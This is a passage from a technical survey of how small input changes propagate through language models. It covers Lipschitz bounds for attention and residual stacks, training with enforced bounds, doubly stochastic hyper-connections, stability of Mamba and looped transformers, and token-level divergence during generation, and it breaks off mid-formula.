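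Nair (2025) proves in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that the softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 in every p-norm, so the softmax itself does not amplify changes in the scores. Earlier analyses typically used a constant of 1. Luo and colleagues also derive 1/2 for the Euclidean norm. In the example with s = 10, moving the first token by 0.01 changes two of its scores by 0.1 in opposite directions. The corresponding weights change by 0.033, which is within Nair's limit, but these weights multiply the values 10 and −10, so the output moves by 0.67. The smaller constant can at most halve the bound for an attention block, and it can't make an infinite bound finite.

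Kim and colleagues proposed an alternative that multiplies two tokens by the same matrix and scores them by the squared distance between the results. This version has a finite Lipschitz constant for every context length n. Their bound on that constant grows roughly as log n in the maximum norm and as √n·log n in the Euclidean norm.

### Bounds for inputs of limited size

Ordinary attention has a Lipschitz constant if no token vector is longer than some limit R. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) points out that normalisation provides such a limit, because it rescales the vectors just before they enter the attention block. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) notes that the set of possible inputs is finite in practice, and therefore bounded.

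In models that generate text, each token can use only itself and earlier tokens. For one attention head of this kind, Castin and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm is at most

√3·‖V‖·√(‖A‖²·R⁴·(n + 1) + n).

The growth with √n occurs because all n tokens can put most of their attention weight on the same token. A change in that token then moves all n outputs, and n equal movements have a combined Euclidean length √n times that of one.

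Castin and colleagues' measurements on the older language models BERT and GPT-2 imply that ‖A‖·R² is at least in the hundreds. If it is 100, the formula gives about 1,700·‖V‖ for a context of 100 tokens. Their bound that does not depend on context length grows exponentially with ‖A‖·R² and is about 10^89·‖V‖ in this case. They show that no bound of this kind can be much smaller, because some inputs produce exponential growth.

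Such inputs are rare. As all the token vectors grow in proportion, the amplification of small changes settles at no more than ‖V‖·√n for almost every arrangement of them, or 10·‖V‖ for 100 tokens. This happens because each token comes to put nearly all its attention weight on one other token, and a small change no longer shifts the weights. Castin and colleagues call this limiting case an oversimplified model of real attention, which usually spreads its weight over several tokens.

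They also measured the amplification on passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and news items, using up to 100 tokens. In BERT and an untrained GPT-2, it grew roughly as n^(1/4), so making the context 16 times as long roughly doubled it. When they fed specially constructed vectors into the attention blocks, it grew as √n, but those vectors need not correspond to any text. In trained GPT-2, however, the amplification on real text could grow faster than √n, apparently because token vectors were larger in longer contexts.

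Normalisation can also amplify perturbations. It divides each vector by its root-mean-square (RMS) size, which is its Euclidean length divided by the square root of the number of coordinates. A vector of RMS size 0.01 becomes 100 times as large, and so does the difference between two vectors of that size. Most software adds a small constant to the mean square to avoid dividing by zero, and a constant of 10⁻⁶ caps the amplification at 1,000. The bound for a whole layer must include this factor as well as the one for attention.

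### How residual connections compound a bound

As in image networks, a residual layer x + block(x) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + c if its block has constant c, and the bounds of successive residual layers multiply. A 12-layer transformer has 24 blocks, one attention and one feed-forward block per layer. Even if each block has a constant of 1, the bound for the whole stack is 2^24, or about 17 million.

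Some networks reach this bound. Each layer exactly doubles every difference if its block copies the input. But a block that returns −x cancels every difference, and its constant is also 1. What matters is the direction of the block's response. If a block turns a difference δ into a response r, then

‖δ + r‖² = ‖δ‖² + ‖r‖² + 2·δᵀr.

When r is as long as δ and at right angles to it, the difference grows by a factor of √2 per block, or 4,096 over 24 blocks. When r is a tenth as long and still at right angles, the difference grows by 13% over the same 24 blocks. The bound for c = 0.1 is a factor of 1.1^24, or about 9.9.

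The bound of 2^24 gives a valid but useless certificate. With a margin of 10 between the top two logits, the margin formula guarantees that the top token stays the same only for changes of Euclidean length below 0.0000004. Neighbouring 16-bit numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart, so that format cannot represent such a small change to a value in that range.

### Training with an enforced bound

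In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tested how well a transformer can predict text if its Lipschitz bound stays below a fixed limit throughout training. They measured the difference between two inputs as the largest RMS difference at any token position, and changed the standard transformer design in several ways.

- They limited the norm of every weight matrix after each training step.
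- They replaced x + block(x) with ((N − 1)/N)·x + (1/N)·block(x), where N is the number of layers. If the block's constant is at most 1, so is the layer's.
- They divided attention scores by d, the number of coordinates in the vectors being compared, instead of the usual √d. The usual choice suits unrelated vectors, but two perfectly aligned vectors of RMS size 1 have a dot product of d.
- They removed normalisation and used an activation function whose slope never exceeds 1.

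There are several ways to limit the singular values of a weight matrix. Spectral normalisation divides the whole matrix by its largest singular value, which also shrinks singular values that were already small enough. Newhouse and colleagues' "spectral soft cap" uses polynomials to reduce mainly the singular values near or above the limit, and a "hard cap" comes closer to reducing only those above it.

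The choice of optimiser also affects the sensitivity bound. Muon, a recent optimiser, limits the norm of each update to the learning rate η. Ordinary weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − λη at each step, so a matrix with norm at most 1/λ stays within that limit: (1 − λη)/λ + η = 1/λ. The more common AdamW has no such limit on its updates. Across 2,400 small training runs, Muon gave better predictions and smaller bounds on sensitivity than AdamW.

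At small scale, the constraint seemed to do little harm to performance. A transformer with about 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 reached a loss of 1.29 on Shakespeare's text, which is better (lower) than the 1.47 of a published baseline. But the baseline used a different optimiser, and Newhouse and colleagues warn that its developer may not have tuned it carefully.

They then trained models with 145 million parameters on web text. The baseline came from a public competition to train a GPT-2-style model as fast as possible. LipsFormer is an earlier design that does not limit the weights during training. Accuracy is the share of next tokens predicted correctly, and the last column gives the largest value they observed inside the network on a test batch.

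| Model | Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens (billions) | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition baseline | None | None | 0.7 | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer | None | 10^130 | 0.7 | 30.1% | 61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 0.7 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Hard cap | 8 | 10^105 | 0.7 | 34.8% | 71 |
| Soft cap | 8 | 10^110 | 0.7 | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalisation | 8 | 10^134 | 0.7 | 36.2% | 103 |
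| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10^264 | 2.8 | 39.5% | 160 |

The model with a bound of 10 was much worse at predicting text than the baseline. Its loss of 5.05 corresponds to choosing among about 156 equally likely tokens, compared with about 27 for the baseline's loss of 3.28.

The model that matched the baseline trained on four times as many tokens, so the comparison understates how much the constraint hurt performance. But 10^264 is only an upper bound for that model, and the experiment does not show that good predictions require a Lipschitz constant anywhere near that large. The bound combines the worst case at every step. With weight norms of 16, the two matrices of a feed-forward block can together amplify a difference 256 times. The bound for attention depends on the size of the vectors, which are also assumed to have grown as much as possible in every earlier layer. The largest activation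 in this model was only 160, however, and Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the model operates far from the worst case.

Even a bound of 10 guarantees the choice of token only against very small changes to the embeddings. If we measure the logits by RMS size too, a single logit in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can change by √50,000, or about 224, times the RMS change. With a margin of 3, the bound therefore guarantees the top token only against embedding changes of RMS size below 0.001, while the embeddings have an RMS size of up to 1. Replacing a word usually changes them by much more.

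Limiting the weights made training more stable. The modified model, which had no normalisation, diverged without the limits but trained steadily with them.

### Non-expansive mixing at large scale

Developers of much larger models have used a related constraint on one part of the network. Hyper-connections, introduced in 2024, replace the single running state of a transformer with several parallel streams. At each layer, a small learned matrix B mixes the streams, and the block's output enters through two further sets of weights, a and c:

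X(k+1) = B·X(k) + c·block(a·X(k)).

The mixing matrices multiply over many layers, and nothing keeps their product small. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a 27-billion-parameter model of this kind at DeepSeek and measured the largest row or column sum of the product, which indicates how much the mixing alone can amplify a signal. This sum peaked at about 3,000, and the training loss rose suddenly after about 12,000 steps.

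They fixed this by making B doubly stochastic, meaning its entries are non-negative and every row and column sums to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones. As *cmHC* (2026) explains, such a matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1, so it cannot amplify the signal. The product of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so the guarantee holds at any depth. The matrices do not contract either, because a difference that is the same in every stream passes through unchanged.

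To compute B, Xie and colleagues make all entries of a learned matrix positive and then rescale its columns and rows in turn, 20 times. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) points out that a finite number of rescalings does not give an exactly doubly stochastic matrix. The measured gain of the product was up to 1.6 rather than 1, still far below 3,000. With four streams, the method increased training time by 6.7%. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, the model scored 63.4%, compared with 63.0% for unconstrained hyper-connections and 59.0% for an ordinary residual design. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek has since used the method in a model with 1.6 trillion parameters.

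This constraint limits the size of the signal in each run, which helps training, but it does not make the model non-expansive, because the distance between two runs can still grow. The constraint does not cover the attention and feed-forward blocks, whose outputs enter with weights of up to 2. B also depends on the input, so two runs use different matrices. Suppose two streams hold the values 10 and −10, and the first new value is 0.9 times the first plus 0.1 times the second, or 8. If a small change in the input shifts the weights to 0.8 and 0.2, the new value is 6. Both matrices have norm 1, but this value now differs by 2 between the runs.

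### Measuring the parts of a trained model

Jaca and colleagues measured how each part of a trained transformer, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, responds to small changes. For each part, they computed the Jacobian at states the model reached while processing text. The Jacobian's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it stretches a small change. For feed-forward blocks, they also computed the mean squared stretching over random directions. They found the same pattern in Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

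The feed-forward blocks had a spectral norm above 1 in every layer. On average, they also stretched random differences in all but the first few layers, most strongly near the end of the network.

The attention blocks also had a norm above 1 in every layer, and it grew roughly as √n with the context length n. Jaca and colleagues separate two effects of a change in the input. The first is on the vectors being averaged, and it cannot amplify a token's difference by more than the norm of the value and output matrices. The second is on the weights of the average, and it gets stronger as the vectors get larger. The second effect would vanish if every token put all its weight on one other token, but in this model the weights stayed spread out, with an entropy between 0.4 and 0.8 of its maximum.

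Normalisation counteracts this stretching. It removes the part of a difference that points along the vector and divides the rest by the vector's RMS size. Suppose the vector has an RMS size of 50 and the block stretches differences by up to a factor of 20. Without normalisation's learned scale factors, the difference that enters the block is at most a fiftieth of the original, so the block adds at most 0.4 times the original. The residual layer then multiplies the difference by at most 1.4. The residual connection carries forward the part that normalisation removed, which is one reason perturbations persist.

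Jaca and colleagues also added small random changes to one token and followed them through the full network. The difference from the unchanged run grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same through the middle and shrank in the last layers. They suggest that the middle layers mix information from the context and that the last layers converge on a next token, but the measurements do not test this explanation. In the middle layers, the difference was proportional to the initial change, with a fitted exponent of 0.993, where 1 means exact proportionality. For very small changes, rounding error limited how small the difference could get. The proportionality may not hold for a change as large as a different word.

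Farid measured how the stretching changes during training, using saved versions of two small language models, Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-160M (12 layers), on eight prompts with a context of 16 tokens. For each layer, Farid took the logarithm of the Jacobian's largest singular value and subtracted the logarithm of the growth in the state's length, to leave only stretching beyond the state's general growth. The resulting exponent, averaged over layers, rose from 0.75 before training to 2.32 at the end in the smaller model, and from 0.59 to 2.17 in the larger one.

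The network as a whole changed much less. Its exponent per layer, without the correction for the state's growth, rose from 0.87 to about 1.1 in the smaller model and from 0.45 to 0.58 in the larger. Each layer became more sensitive, but the direction it stretched most lined up less and less with the direction the next layer stretched most. Farid measures this alignment by dividing the logarithm of the whole network's stretching by the sum of the logarithms for the individual layers. A ratio of 1 would mean that the most stretched directions line up perfectly. In Pythia-160M, the ratio fell from 0.52 to 0.22.

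### Why bounds and measurements differ so much

Farid's figures for Pythia-160M imply that, after training, the whole network stretched a tiny change by a factor of up to about e^(12 × 0.58), or 1,000. Multiplying the largest stretching factors of the separate layers gives about 5 × 10^13, which is 50 billion times too high. Before training, the network's largest stretching factor was about 220 and the product was about 30,000. Training therefore raised the product by a factor of more than a billion, while the actual stretching increased less than fivefold.

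For example, suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 10. Each layer has a norm of 10, so the product of the norms is 100, but the two layers together leave every difference between inputs unchanged.

These figures are already based on how the layers behave on real text. A global bound must also cover inputs that may never occur, such as tokens arranged to make attention as sensitive as possible or vectors so small that normalisation greatly enlarges them. This is another reason a bound can reach 10^264 in a model whose largest activation is 160.

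Testing with random changes also lowers the measured sensitivity. Suppose a Jacobian in 1,000 dimensions stretches one direction 100 times and removes all the others. Its norm is 100, and an adversary who can choose the direction of the change gets that full factor. A random change typically has about 1/√1,000 of its length in the stretched direction, so it grows only about threefold.

| Quantity | Inputs covered | Direction of the change | Claim it can support |
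|---|---|---|---|
| Global Lipschitz bound | All | Worst | No change below a stated size can alter the output |
| Bound for limited vectors | All within the limit | Worst | The same, if both inputs stay within the limit |
| Jacobian norm of the whole network | Those tested | Worst | How much a tiny change can grow near these inputs |
| Response to random changes | Those tested | Random | How much a typical small change grows near these inputs |

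A loose Lipschitz bound can still be useful. Meyer and colleagues used Lipschitz bounds for transformers to prove a limit on how much new information a model can memorise from text or vectors placed before its input, however long that addition is. Their proof only needs the Lipschitz constant to be finite.

Measurements can disprove a claim of low sensitivity but, like any check at sampled points, cannot prove one. If a tiny change grows 1,000-fold near one prompt, the network's Lipschitz constant in that norm is at least 1,000. Even if the bank's assistant showed low stretching near each of the 1,000 test wordings, it could still treat those wordings differently, because the Jacobian at one wording does not describe the jump to another. Measurements are more useful for finding the layers where differences grow or for comparing versions of a model. However, Farid leaves open whether the alignment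 ratio predicts robustness and whether larger models follow the same pattern.

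## Stability of state-space and looped language models

Newer language models such as state-space models and some looped transformers have a setting for how quickly earlier differences in their state fade, which standard transformers lack. State-space models such as Mamba carry a recurrent state from token to token and multiply it by a retention factor below 1 each time. Looped transformers pass the same text through one block of layers several times, and some scale down the old state on every pass. The usual argument for stability in both families relies on this factor, which describes only part of the update.

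### Mamba under a shared input

Mamba's state consists of many separate numbers. In the notation of Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, each one follows

h(t) = a(t)·h(t−1) + (1 − a(t))·c(t), with a(t) = exp(−λ·Δ(t)).

The decay rate λ is fixed and positive, while the model computes the timescale Δ(t) and the target c(t) from its input at each token. The new state is a weighted average of the old state and the target, so a large timescale overwrites most of the old state and a small one leaves it almost unchanged. Such models are called selective because the input sets the gate a(t).

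If two runs start from different states h and g but receive the same inputs, they have the same gates and targets. The targets cancel:

h(t) − g(t) = a(t)·(h(t−1) − g(t−1)).

The gap shrinks at every token, but contraction also requires a fixed factor below 1, which Mamba does not guarantee. Its formula keeps the timescale positive, but some inputs can bring it arbitrarily close to zero. For one small trained model, the best lower limit that Humphries and Midgley could certify was about 10^−21. With λ = 1 and a constant timescale of 0.1, the gap falls to 0.7% of its initial size after 50 tokens. With a timescale of 0.001, 95% of the gap remains after the same number of tokens. If the timescale falls as 1/t², the gap keeps shrinking but never drops below 19% of its initial size.

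This argument also covers only one layer. If two runs process the same text but have different first-layer states, the second layer receives different inputs, so its gates can differ too.

### Two inputs, two gates

Now let the inputs differ, so that the second run has state g, gate b and target d. Subtracting one update from the other gives

gap(t) = a(t)·gap(t−1) + (1 − a(t))·(c(t) − d(t)) + (a(t) − b(t))·(g(t−1) − d(t)).

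The last term is new, and it can separate two runs that have the same state and target. Suppose both runs have state 1 and target −1, but the first retains 0.9 of its state and the second retains 0.5. The first state becomes 0.8 and the second becomes 0.

Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024), in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, prove that Mamba's largest Lyapunov exponent is never positive. The derivative of each state with respect to the previous one is a(t), so the exponent for one number in the state is −λ times the average timescale. The theorem's wording covers small changes to the input, but this derivative leaves out the input's effect on the gates, so the proof in effect holds the gates fixed, as Humphries and Midgley point out. The exponent can also be zero, in which case a difference need not fade.

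Halloran and colleagues tested the effect of rounding by measuring how much a model's accuracy on MMLU changed when it ran in either of two 16-bit formats instead of a 32-bit one. In one format the average change was 0.10 percentage points for Mamba and 0.13 for Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text. In the other it was 0.48 and 0.41, so Mamba had no clear advantage. Fine-tuning in 16 bits, however, changed Mamba's accuracy less than Pythia's. These results are all averages, so they are weak evidence of consistency on a given question.

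Zubić and Scaramuzza (2025), in *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, distinguish between a token's role as a selection signal, which sets the gates of a selective model, and its role as a driving input, which adds to the state. They assume that the undriven state decays at some minimum rate for every value of the selection signal, measured in a single weighted distance, and that the driving input enters with limited strength. Under these assumptions, the size of the state stays below a decaying multiple of its initial size plus a term that grows with the largest driving input.

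Once the selection signal is fixed, the system is linear, so the difference between two runs obeys the same equation and bound. The system is therefore incrementally input-to-state stable for runs with identical gates and different driving inputs. But in Mamba, each token supplies both signals, so changing a token also changes the gates. The theorem still limits the size of each run, but it doesn't give a bound on their difference that shrinks as the inputs become more similar. Guaranteeing a minimum decay rate per token would also require a lower limit on the timescale.

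Zubić and Scaramuzza turned passivity, a weaker, related condition, into a training penalty. Passivity means that the state never releases more energy than the input has supplied. For each token, they build a matrix that has no positive eigenvalue if the update meets a version of this condition, and they penalise the largest positive eigenvalue. They tested the penalty in a forecasting model that combines a Mamba branch with an attention branch, using seven datasets and four forecast lengths for each. The average violation fell by about 92%, from 0.0358 to 0.0029, and the error on clean data changed by less than 0.018%. The largest eigenvalue fell only from 2.60 to 1.90, so some tokens still violated the condition.

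They then corrupted the test inputs with noise, spikes, gaps and similar faults. The penalty again reduced the violations, from 0.0235 to 0.0051, but the forecasting error was 0.708 with or without it. A more stable Mamba core did not make the forecasts more robust, probably because the rest of the network determined much of how the faults affected the error.

### A bound for every sequence length

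Humphries and Midgley allow the gates to differ. They assume that at every step the two timescales differ by at most a factor e^ρ and the two targets by at most η, and that the second run's targets and starting state lie between −M and M. They prove that the gates then satisfy

|a(t) − b(t)| ≤ (e^ρ − 1)·(1 − a(t)).

When retention is close to 1, the difference between the gates is therefore small as well. The second run's state is never more than 2M from its target, so the equation for the gap gives

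|gap(t)| ≤ a(t)·|gap(t−1)| + (1 − a(t))·E, with E = η + 2M·(e^ρ − 1).

The right side is a weighted average of the old gap and E, so the gap can never exceed the larger of E and the initial gap, however long the sequence. If M = 1, the targets agree and the timescales differ by up to 10%, then E is 0.2. Humphries and Midgley construct runs whose gap comes close to 0.095, so no bound based on the same quantities could be much lower than half of theirs. Once the timescales can differ by a factor of two, E reaches 2M + η, which is no better than the bound from the range of the states alone.

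Measuring timescales by their ratio makes the bound independent of sequence length. An earlier type of bound uses their difference and grows in proportion to the length unless the timescale has a lower limit. Humphries and Midgley compared the two on small models trained on one day of stock-market orders. In a model with timescales limited to a fixed range, the earlier type was tighter for the first 8 steps but about 540 times larger after 5,000. With Mamba's timescale formula, it was looser at every length.

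Even the better bound is very loose for a whole Mamba block. In one case it allows a change of one millionth in the block's normalised input to move an output by about 9. Gradient-based attacks found effects 300,000 to 3 million times smaller than the bounds allowed. Most of the looseness comes from covering every possible input, since bounds computed around one known input were within a factor of 13 of the effects the attacks found. The theorem also assumes an exact form of the update. Mamba's released code uses a slightly different input term, and the result holds for that version only if the timescale has an upper limit.

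### Why a looped transformer needs to reread the question

A looped transformer updates its hidden state by h(k+1) = F(h(k)), where k is the number of passes through the same block. More loops add computation without adding weights, so in principle the model could use extra loops on harder problems. Extra loops are safe only if the state settles at a fixed point and stays there. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) shows that there is a dilemma for models that receive the question only as their starting state.

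If F is a contraction, it has one fixed point, and every question leads to the same answer. A map with several fixed points is slightly better because different questions can lead to different answers. But Labovich proves, under a mild condition, that the fixed points are isolated for almost all weights, so the question only selects one from a predetermined set. In the earlier map 1.2·tanh(x), for example, only the sign of the starting state affects where a run ends. Near an attracting fixed point, the effect of a small change to the question shrinks exponentially with the number of loops, so there is little training signal for improving the selection. If a fixed point repels in even one direction, almost every nearby run moves away from it, so the model does not reach it in practice.

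Many looped models avoid this by feeding the question u into every loop, which Labovich calls recall. The update becomes h(k+1) = F(h(k), u), and the fixed point h* can vary smoothly with the question. If all eigenvalues of ∂F/∂h at the fixed point are smaller than 1 in size, then

dh*/du = (I − ∂F/∂h)^(−1)·∂F/∂u.

For F = 0.5h + u, every run converges to 2u, which depends on the question u but not on the starting state. The inverse matrix plays the same role as 1/(1 − q) in the basic bounds, so a model that settles slowly may also give quite different answers to two similar questions.

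Labovich trained small models on chess, sudoku and prefix sums (running totals over a string of bits). On problems harder than those in training, the best model with recall beat the best one without it in every comparison. Models without recall solved no prefix sums when the strings grew from 32 bits to 512. Normalising the state after each loop raised the best score by another 13 points on sudoku and 4.5 on chess. In the sudoku models Labovich examined, every state that settled had a Jacobian whose spectral radius (the magnitude of its largest eigenvalue) was below 1. These conditions are local, so they do not guarantee that a run reaches the fixed point or limit how differently the model behaves on two questions that are far apart.

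Proving that the whole update contracts requires much stricter assumptions. *Energy-Entropy Regularization* (Lam, 2026) gives a sufficient condition for a single attention head that receives the input again at each loop. The input and the state must each have a total length of at most 1 over all tokens, and the norm of the value matrix must be small enough to offset the sharpness of the attention. In one version of the formula, the sharpness term is 1 if every token spreads its attention evenly, and √n if each of the n tokens attends to just one. With 1,000 tokens that each attend to just one, the value matrix's norm would have to be below about 0.03. The proof does not apply to the model that Lam trained, because that model adds each update to the old state and the theorem's iteration does not.

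### Low retention is not contraction

Parcae is a looped language model designed for stability. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, write its update as

h(k+1) = A·h(k) + B·e + R(h(k), e),

where e is the processed input and R contains the attention and feed-forward layers. A is a diagonal matrix of retention coefficients, and a formula keeps each of them between 0 and 1. Prairie and colleagues justify this limit by dropping R, which leaves a linear system that is stable when the coefficients are below 1.

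The limit made training much more reliable. An earlier looped design diverged at four of five learning rates and a version with extra normalisation diverged at three, while Parcae trained at all five. In the runs that diverged, the spectral radius of A had reached 1 or more.

But R can undo the shrinkage. For example, the map x(k+1) = 0.1·x(k) − 3·tanh(x(k)) has a retention coefficient of only 0.1, but its slope at zero is −2.9, so it pushes nearby states away from zero. Almost every run ends up alternating between about +2.70 and −2.70.

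Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, found similar behaviour in a small network, a simplified Parcae with 32 channels (a channel is one coordinate of each token's state). Buehlmaier proves that retention below 1 keeps the state bounded and guarantees a fixed point, but the state may never reach it. With random weights and a retention of 0.9, two of ten models had not settled after 20,000 loops.

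In the other eight, the Jacobian of the full update at the fixed point had an average spectral norm of 1.07 and an average spectral radius of 0.974, so a small difference could grow in one loop but eventually died out. When Buehlmaier lowered the retention to 0.3, the average spectral radius fell to 0.841 but the average norm rose to 1.88. The worst growth in a single loop increased because lower retention leaves a smaller state, and normalisation magnifies differences between small states more.

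### Correct answers from unsettled states

Buehlmaier also trained the model to copy a symbol across a sequence in which each position could read only itself and the position before it. In the hardest version, the symbol needed seven loops to arrive, and training always used eight. Accuracy was 100% after eight loops, 89% after nine and 42% after ten, and from twelve loops onwards it was no better than chance. Training had made the fixed point more stable, with a spectral radius of about 0.72 instead of 0.84, but the model could no longer produce the answer once it had settled at that point. When training used between 7 and 16 loops, the model kept the answer for longer, but accuracy still dropped when the number of loops was outside that range.

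Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Looped Models Done Right* that the states of Huginn, a large looped model trained with a random number of loops, approach fixed points, while those of Ouro, another large looped model, do not. They count a token as settled once its state changes by less than 2% in each remaining loop. Tokens in Huginn settle after different numbers of loops, and a later token can settle before an earlier one.

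Looped models allow a practical test of whether their states settle. Attention reads stored data about earlier tokens, and a looped model normally stores a separate copy of this data for each loop. If the states have settled, every loop should be able to use the last loop's copy. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained with a fixed number of loops, solved 50.6% of a set of maths word problems with all the copies and 21.2% with only the last, so it had evidently answered many problems correctly without its states settling.

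The training method affects how much a looped model's predictions worsen when it runs for more loops than it did in training. Huang and colleagues trained models with five loops and then ran them with 64. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by over 25% after ordinary training, but by at most 2% after training in which gradients went through only the last two loops.

A state that changes by less than 2% per loop can still be far from its fixed point. If each step is q times as long as the one before, the remaining distance can be q/(1 − q) times the last step. With a last step of 2%, that is 18% at q = 0.9 and 198% at q = 0.99. A test for settling also compares a run only with its own later states, so runs on two wordings of a question could both settle and still give different answers.

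### Contraction and memory

As in the recurrent networks above, contraction erases useful differences along with unwanted ones. With a contraction factor of 0.9 per step, a difference shrinks to about 0.5% of its original size after 50 steps. A factor closer to 1 allows a longer memory but weakens the bound on the effect of lasting disturbances.

| Contraction factor q | Left after 50 steps | Left after 1,000 steps | Bound on amplification, 1/(1 − q) |
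|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 10^−44 % | 10 |
| 0.99 | 60.5% | 0.004% | 100 |
| 0.999 | 95.1% | 36.8% | 1,000 |
| 0.9999 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 10,000 |

To keep half of an initial difference over a 1,000-token conversation, a model needs a per-token contraction factor q of at least 0.9993. At that value, the effect of a disturbance repeated at every token can build up to about 1,400 times the effect of a single one.

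A model can give some coordinates long memories and others short ones, but the slowest coordinate limits how fast the whole state settles. In Buehlmaier's untrained model, 32 channels with a retention of 0.5 settled in 168 loops. Raising the retention of one channel to 0.99 increased the settling time to 1,535 loops.

Information can also pass through the nonlinear layers, so the retention coefficients do not fully determine memory. When Buehlmaier fixed the retention at zero, the model still learned the copying task in nine of ten runs with eight loops, but it failed when the number of loops varied during training.

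Mamba's gates partly avoid the trade-off. Each new target enters the state with weight 1 − a(t), so a lasting difference between two runs' targets is not amplified if their gates are the same. However, if a(t) is always 0.999, the state takes in only 0.1% of each new target. To store an instruction, the model has to lower a(t) at that token and raise it again afterwards. Setting a(t) to 0.1 at the instruction and 0.9999 for the next 1,000 tokens would preserve about 81% of the instruction's target value.

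One later token with a gate of 0.1 would then erase 90% of what remained. If this were how the bank's assistant stored its instruction never to disclose account details, its safety would depend on which customer messages could push the gate that low. An analysis that holds the gates fixed cannot identify those messages. Humphries and Midgley's bound allows the gates to differ, but it stops being useful when the timescale changes by a factor of two, and between gates of 0.9999 and 0.1 the timescale changes by a factor of about 23,000.

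Contraction across loops is less risky in looped transformers with recall, because it erases the starting state while the model keeps receiving the prompt. The old state can still interfere with the prompt. Huang and colleagues note that in Huginn and Parcae, the component of the state parallel to the input can strengthen or cancel the input. Removing that component before each loop lowered perplexity by 0.3% to 1.4%. Recall preserves the prompt's influence only from loop to loop, and that influence may still fade as the generated text grows longer.

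## Measuring how generated text diverges after a small change

Within one forward pass, a small enough change to the input produces a proportionally small change in the hidden states. Generation breaks this proportionality because the model ends each pass by turning its hidden state into a single token, which either stays the same or is replaced by a different one.

### When a small change alters a token

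The logit of a token v is the dot product w_v·h, where h is the final hidden state and w_v is the token's output vector. If token a leads and token b competes with it, the gap between them is (w_a − w_b)·h. When the hidden state changes by δ, b overtakes a exactly when

(w_b − w_a)·δ > (w_a − w_b)·h.

The left side is at most ‖w_a − w_b‖·‖δ‖. If the difference between the two output vectors has length 2 and the logit gap is 0.01, a change to the hidden state of length 0.005 in the worst direction makes the two logits equal, and a longer one changes which token is chosen. With a gap of 5, the change would need a length of 2.5. Random changes are less effective because, in a hidden state with 1,536 coordinates, a random vector typically has only about 1/39 of its length along any given direction. It would need a length of about 0.2 to close the gap of 0.01, and half of such changes would widen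 the gap instead.

Below this threshold, both runs choose the same token and feed the same embedding into the next pass. The original perturbation can then affect later tokens only through attention to stored data from earlier positions. Once a token differs, the runs continue from different text, and the size of the original perturbation hardly matters.

A one-line map shows why such a jump is weak evidence about Lyapunov exponents. Let x(k+1) = 0.5·x(k) + s, where s is +1 if x(k) is at least zero and −1 otherwise. Two runs that start on the same side of zero approach each other, but runs from 0.001 and −0.001 are 2.001 apart after one step, and their separation approaches 4. The slope is 0.5 everywhere except at zero, so both runs have a Lyapunov exponent of ln 0.5, or about −0.69.

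### Latent differences and sudden jumps

Jaca and colleagues looked for this kind of divergence in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 28 layers. They gave it open-ended prompts, such as a request for a technical review of propulsion systems for interstellar travel, and added random vectors of fixed length, between 0.00025 and 0.0005, to the prompt's embeddings. Smaller changes would have been lost to rounding error in the 16-bit arithmetic, and larger ones could change the first token, so the experiment would only compare two unrelated prompts. The model used greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest logit, so sampling added no randomness.

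In about 90% of pairs, the texts were identical at first while the hidden states differed slightly. The distance between the hidden states could shrink during this period. Then one token changed, and the distance rose quickly until it saturated at the level typical of two different texts. The other 10% followed various patterns.

Jaca and colleagues estimated an exponent by fitting d(t) = d(0)·e^(λt) to the distance between two runs, from the first generated token until the distance saturated. The fits were generally poor because the distance jumped instead of growing steadily. The local exponent was negative before the jump and positive during it, so the estimate depended on which part of the run they fitted. They concluded that the exponent can't be estimated robustly because tokens are discrete, and instead used the first-divergence time, which is the number of generated tokens until the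 two runs first choose different tokens. This time varied widely between pairs of runs.

They also limited how far back each token could attend, using a perturbation of length 0.0001.

- With a window of one token, each position saw only itself, and the runs never diverged.
- With very small windows, the runs diverged almost at once.
- With intermediate windows, the perturbation failed to change the first few tokens. Identical tokens then filled the window, the perturbed prompt dropped out of it, and the runs never diverged.
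- With large windows, the prompt stayed within reach and the runs diverged again, but later.

The intermediate case is a form of incremental stability. If every layer has a window of w tokens, each layer can carry information forward by at most w − 1 positions. A 28-layer model therefore computes exactly the same state in both runs once they have shared the last 28·(w − 1) + 1 tokens, including the current one. An ordinary transformer that attends to its whole context has no such mechanism for removing the effect of an earlier difference.

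Jaca and colleagues interpret their results as signs of chaos, and also cite recurring patterns in the hidden states and estimates of their fractal dimension. The divergence data alone do not establish chaos, since the one-line map above produces a similar jump without being chaotic. They do show that a perturbation far too small for any user to make can eventually change the text. This part of the study covered only one model.

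### A loop that feeds back averages

An exponent is easier to measure if the model never has to choose a token. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied a loop in which a language model reads a fixed prompt followed by one vector x, and the average embedding of its predicted next token replaces x:

F(x) = Σ_v p_v(x)·e_v,

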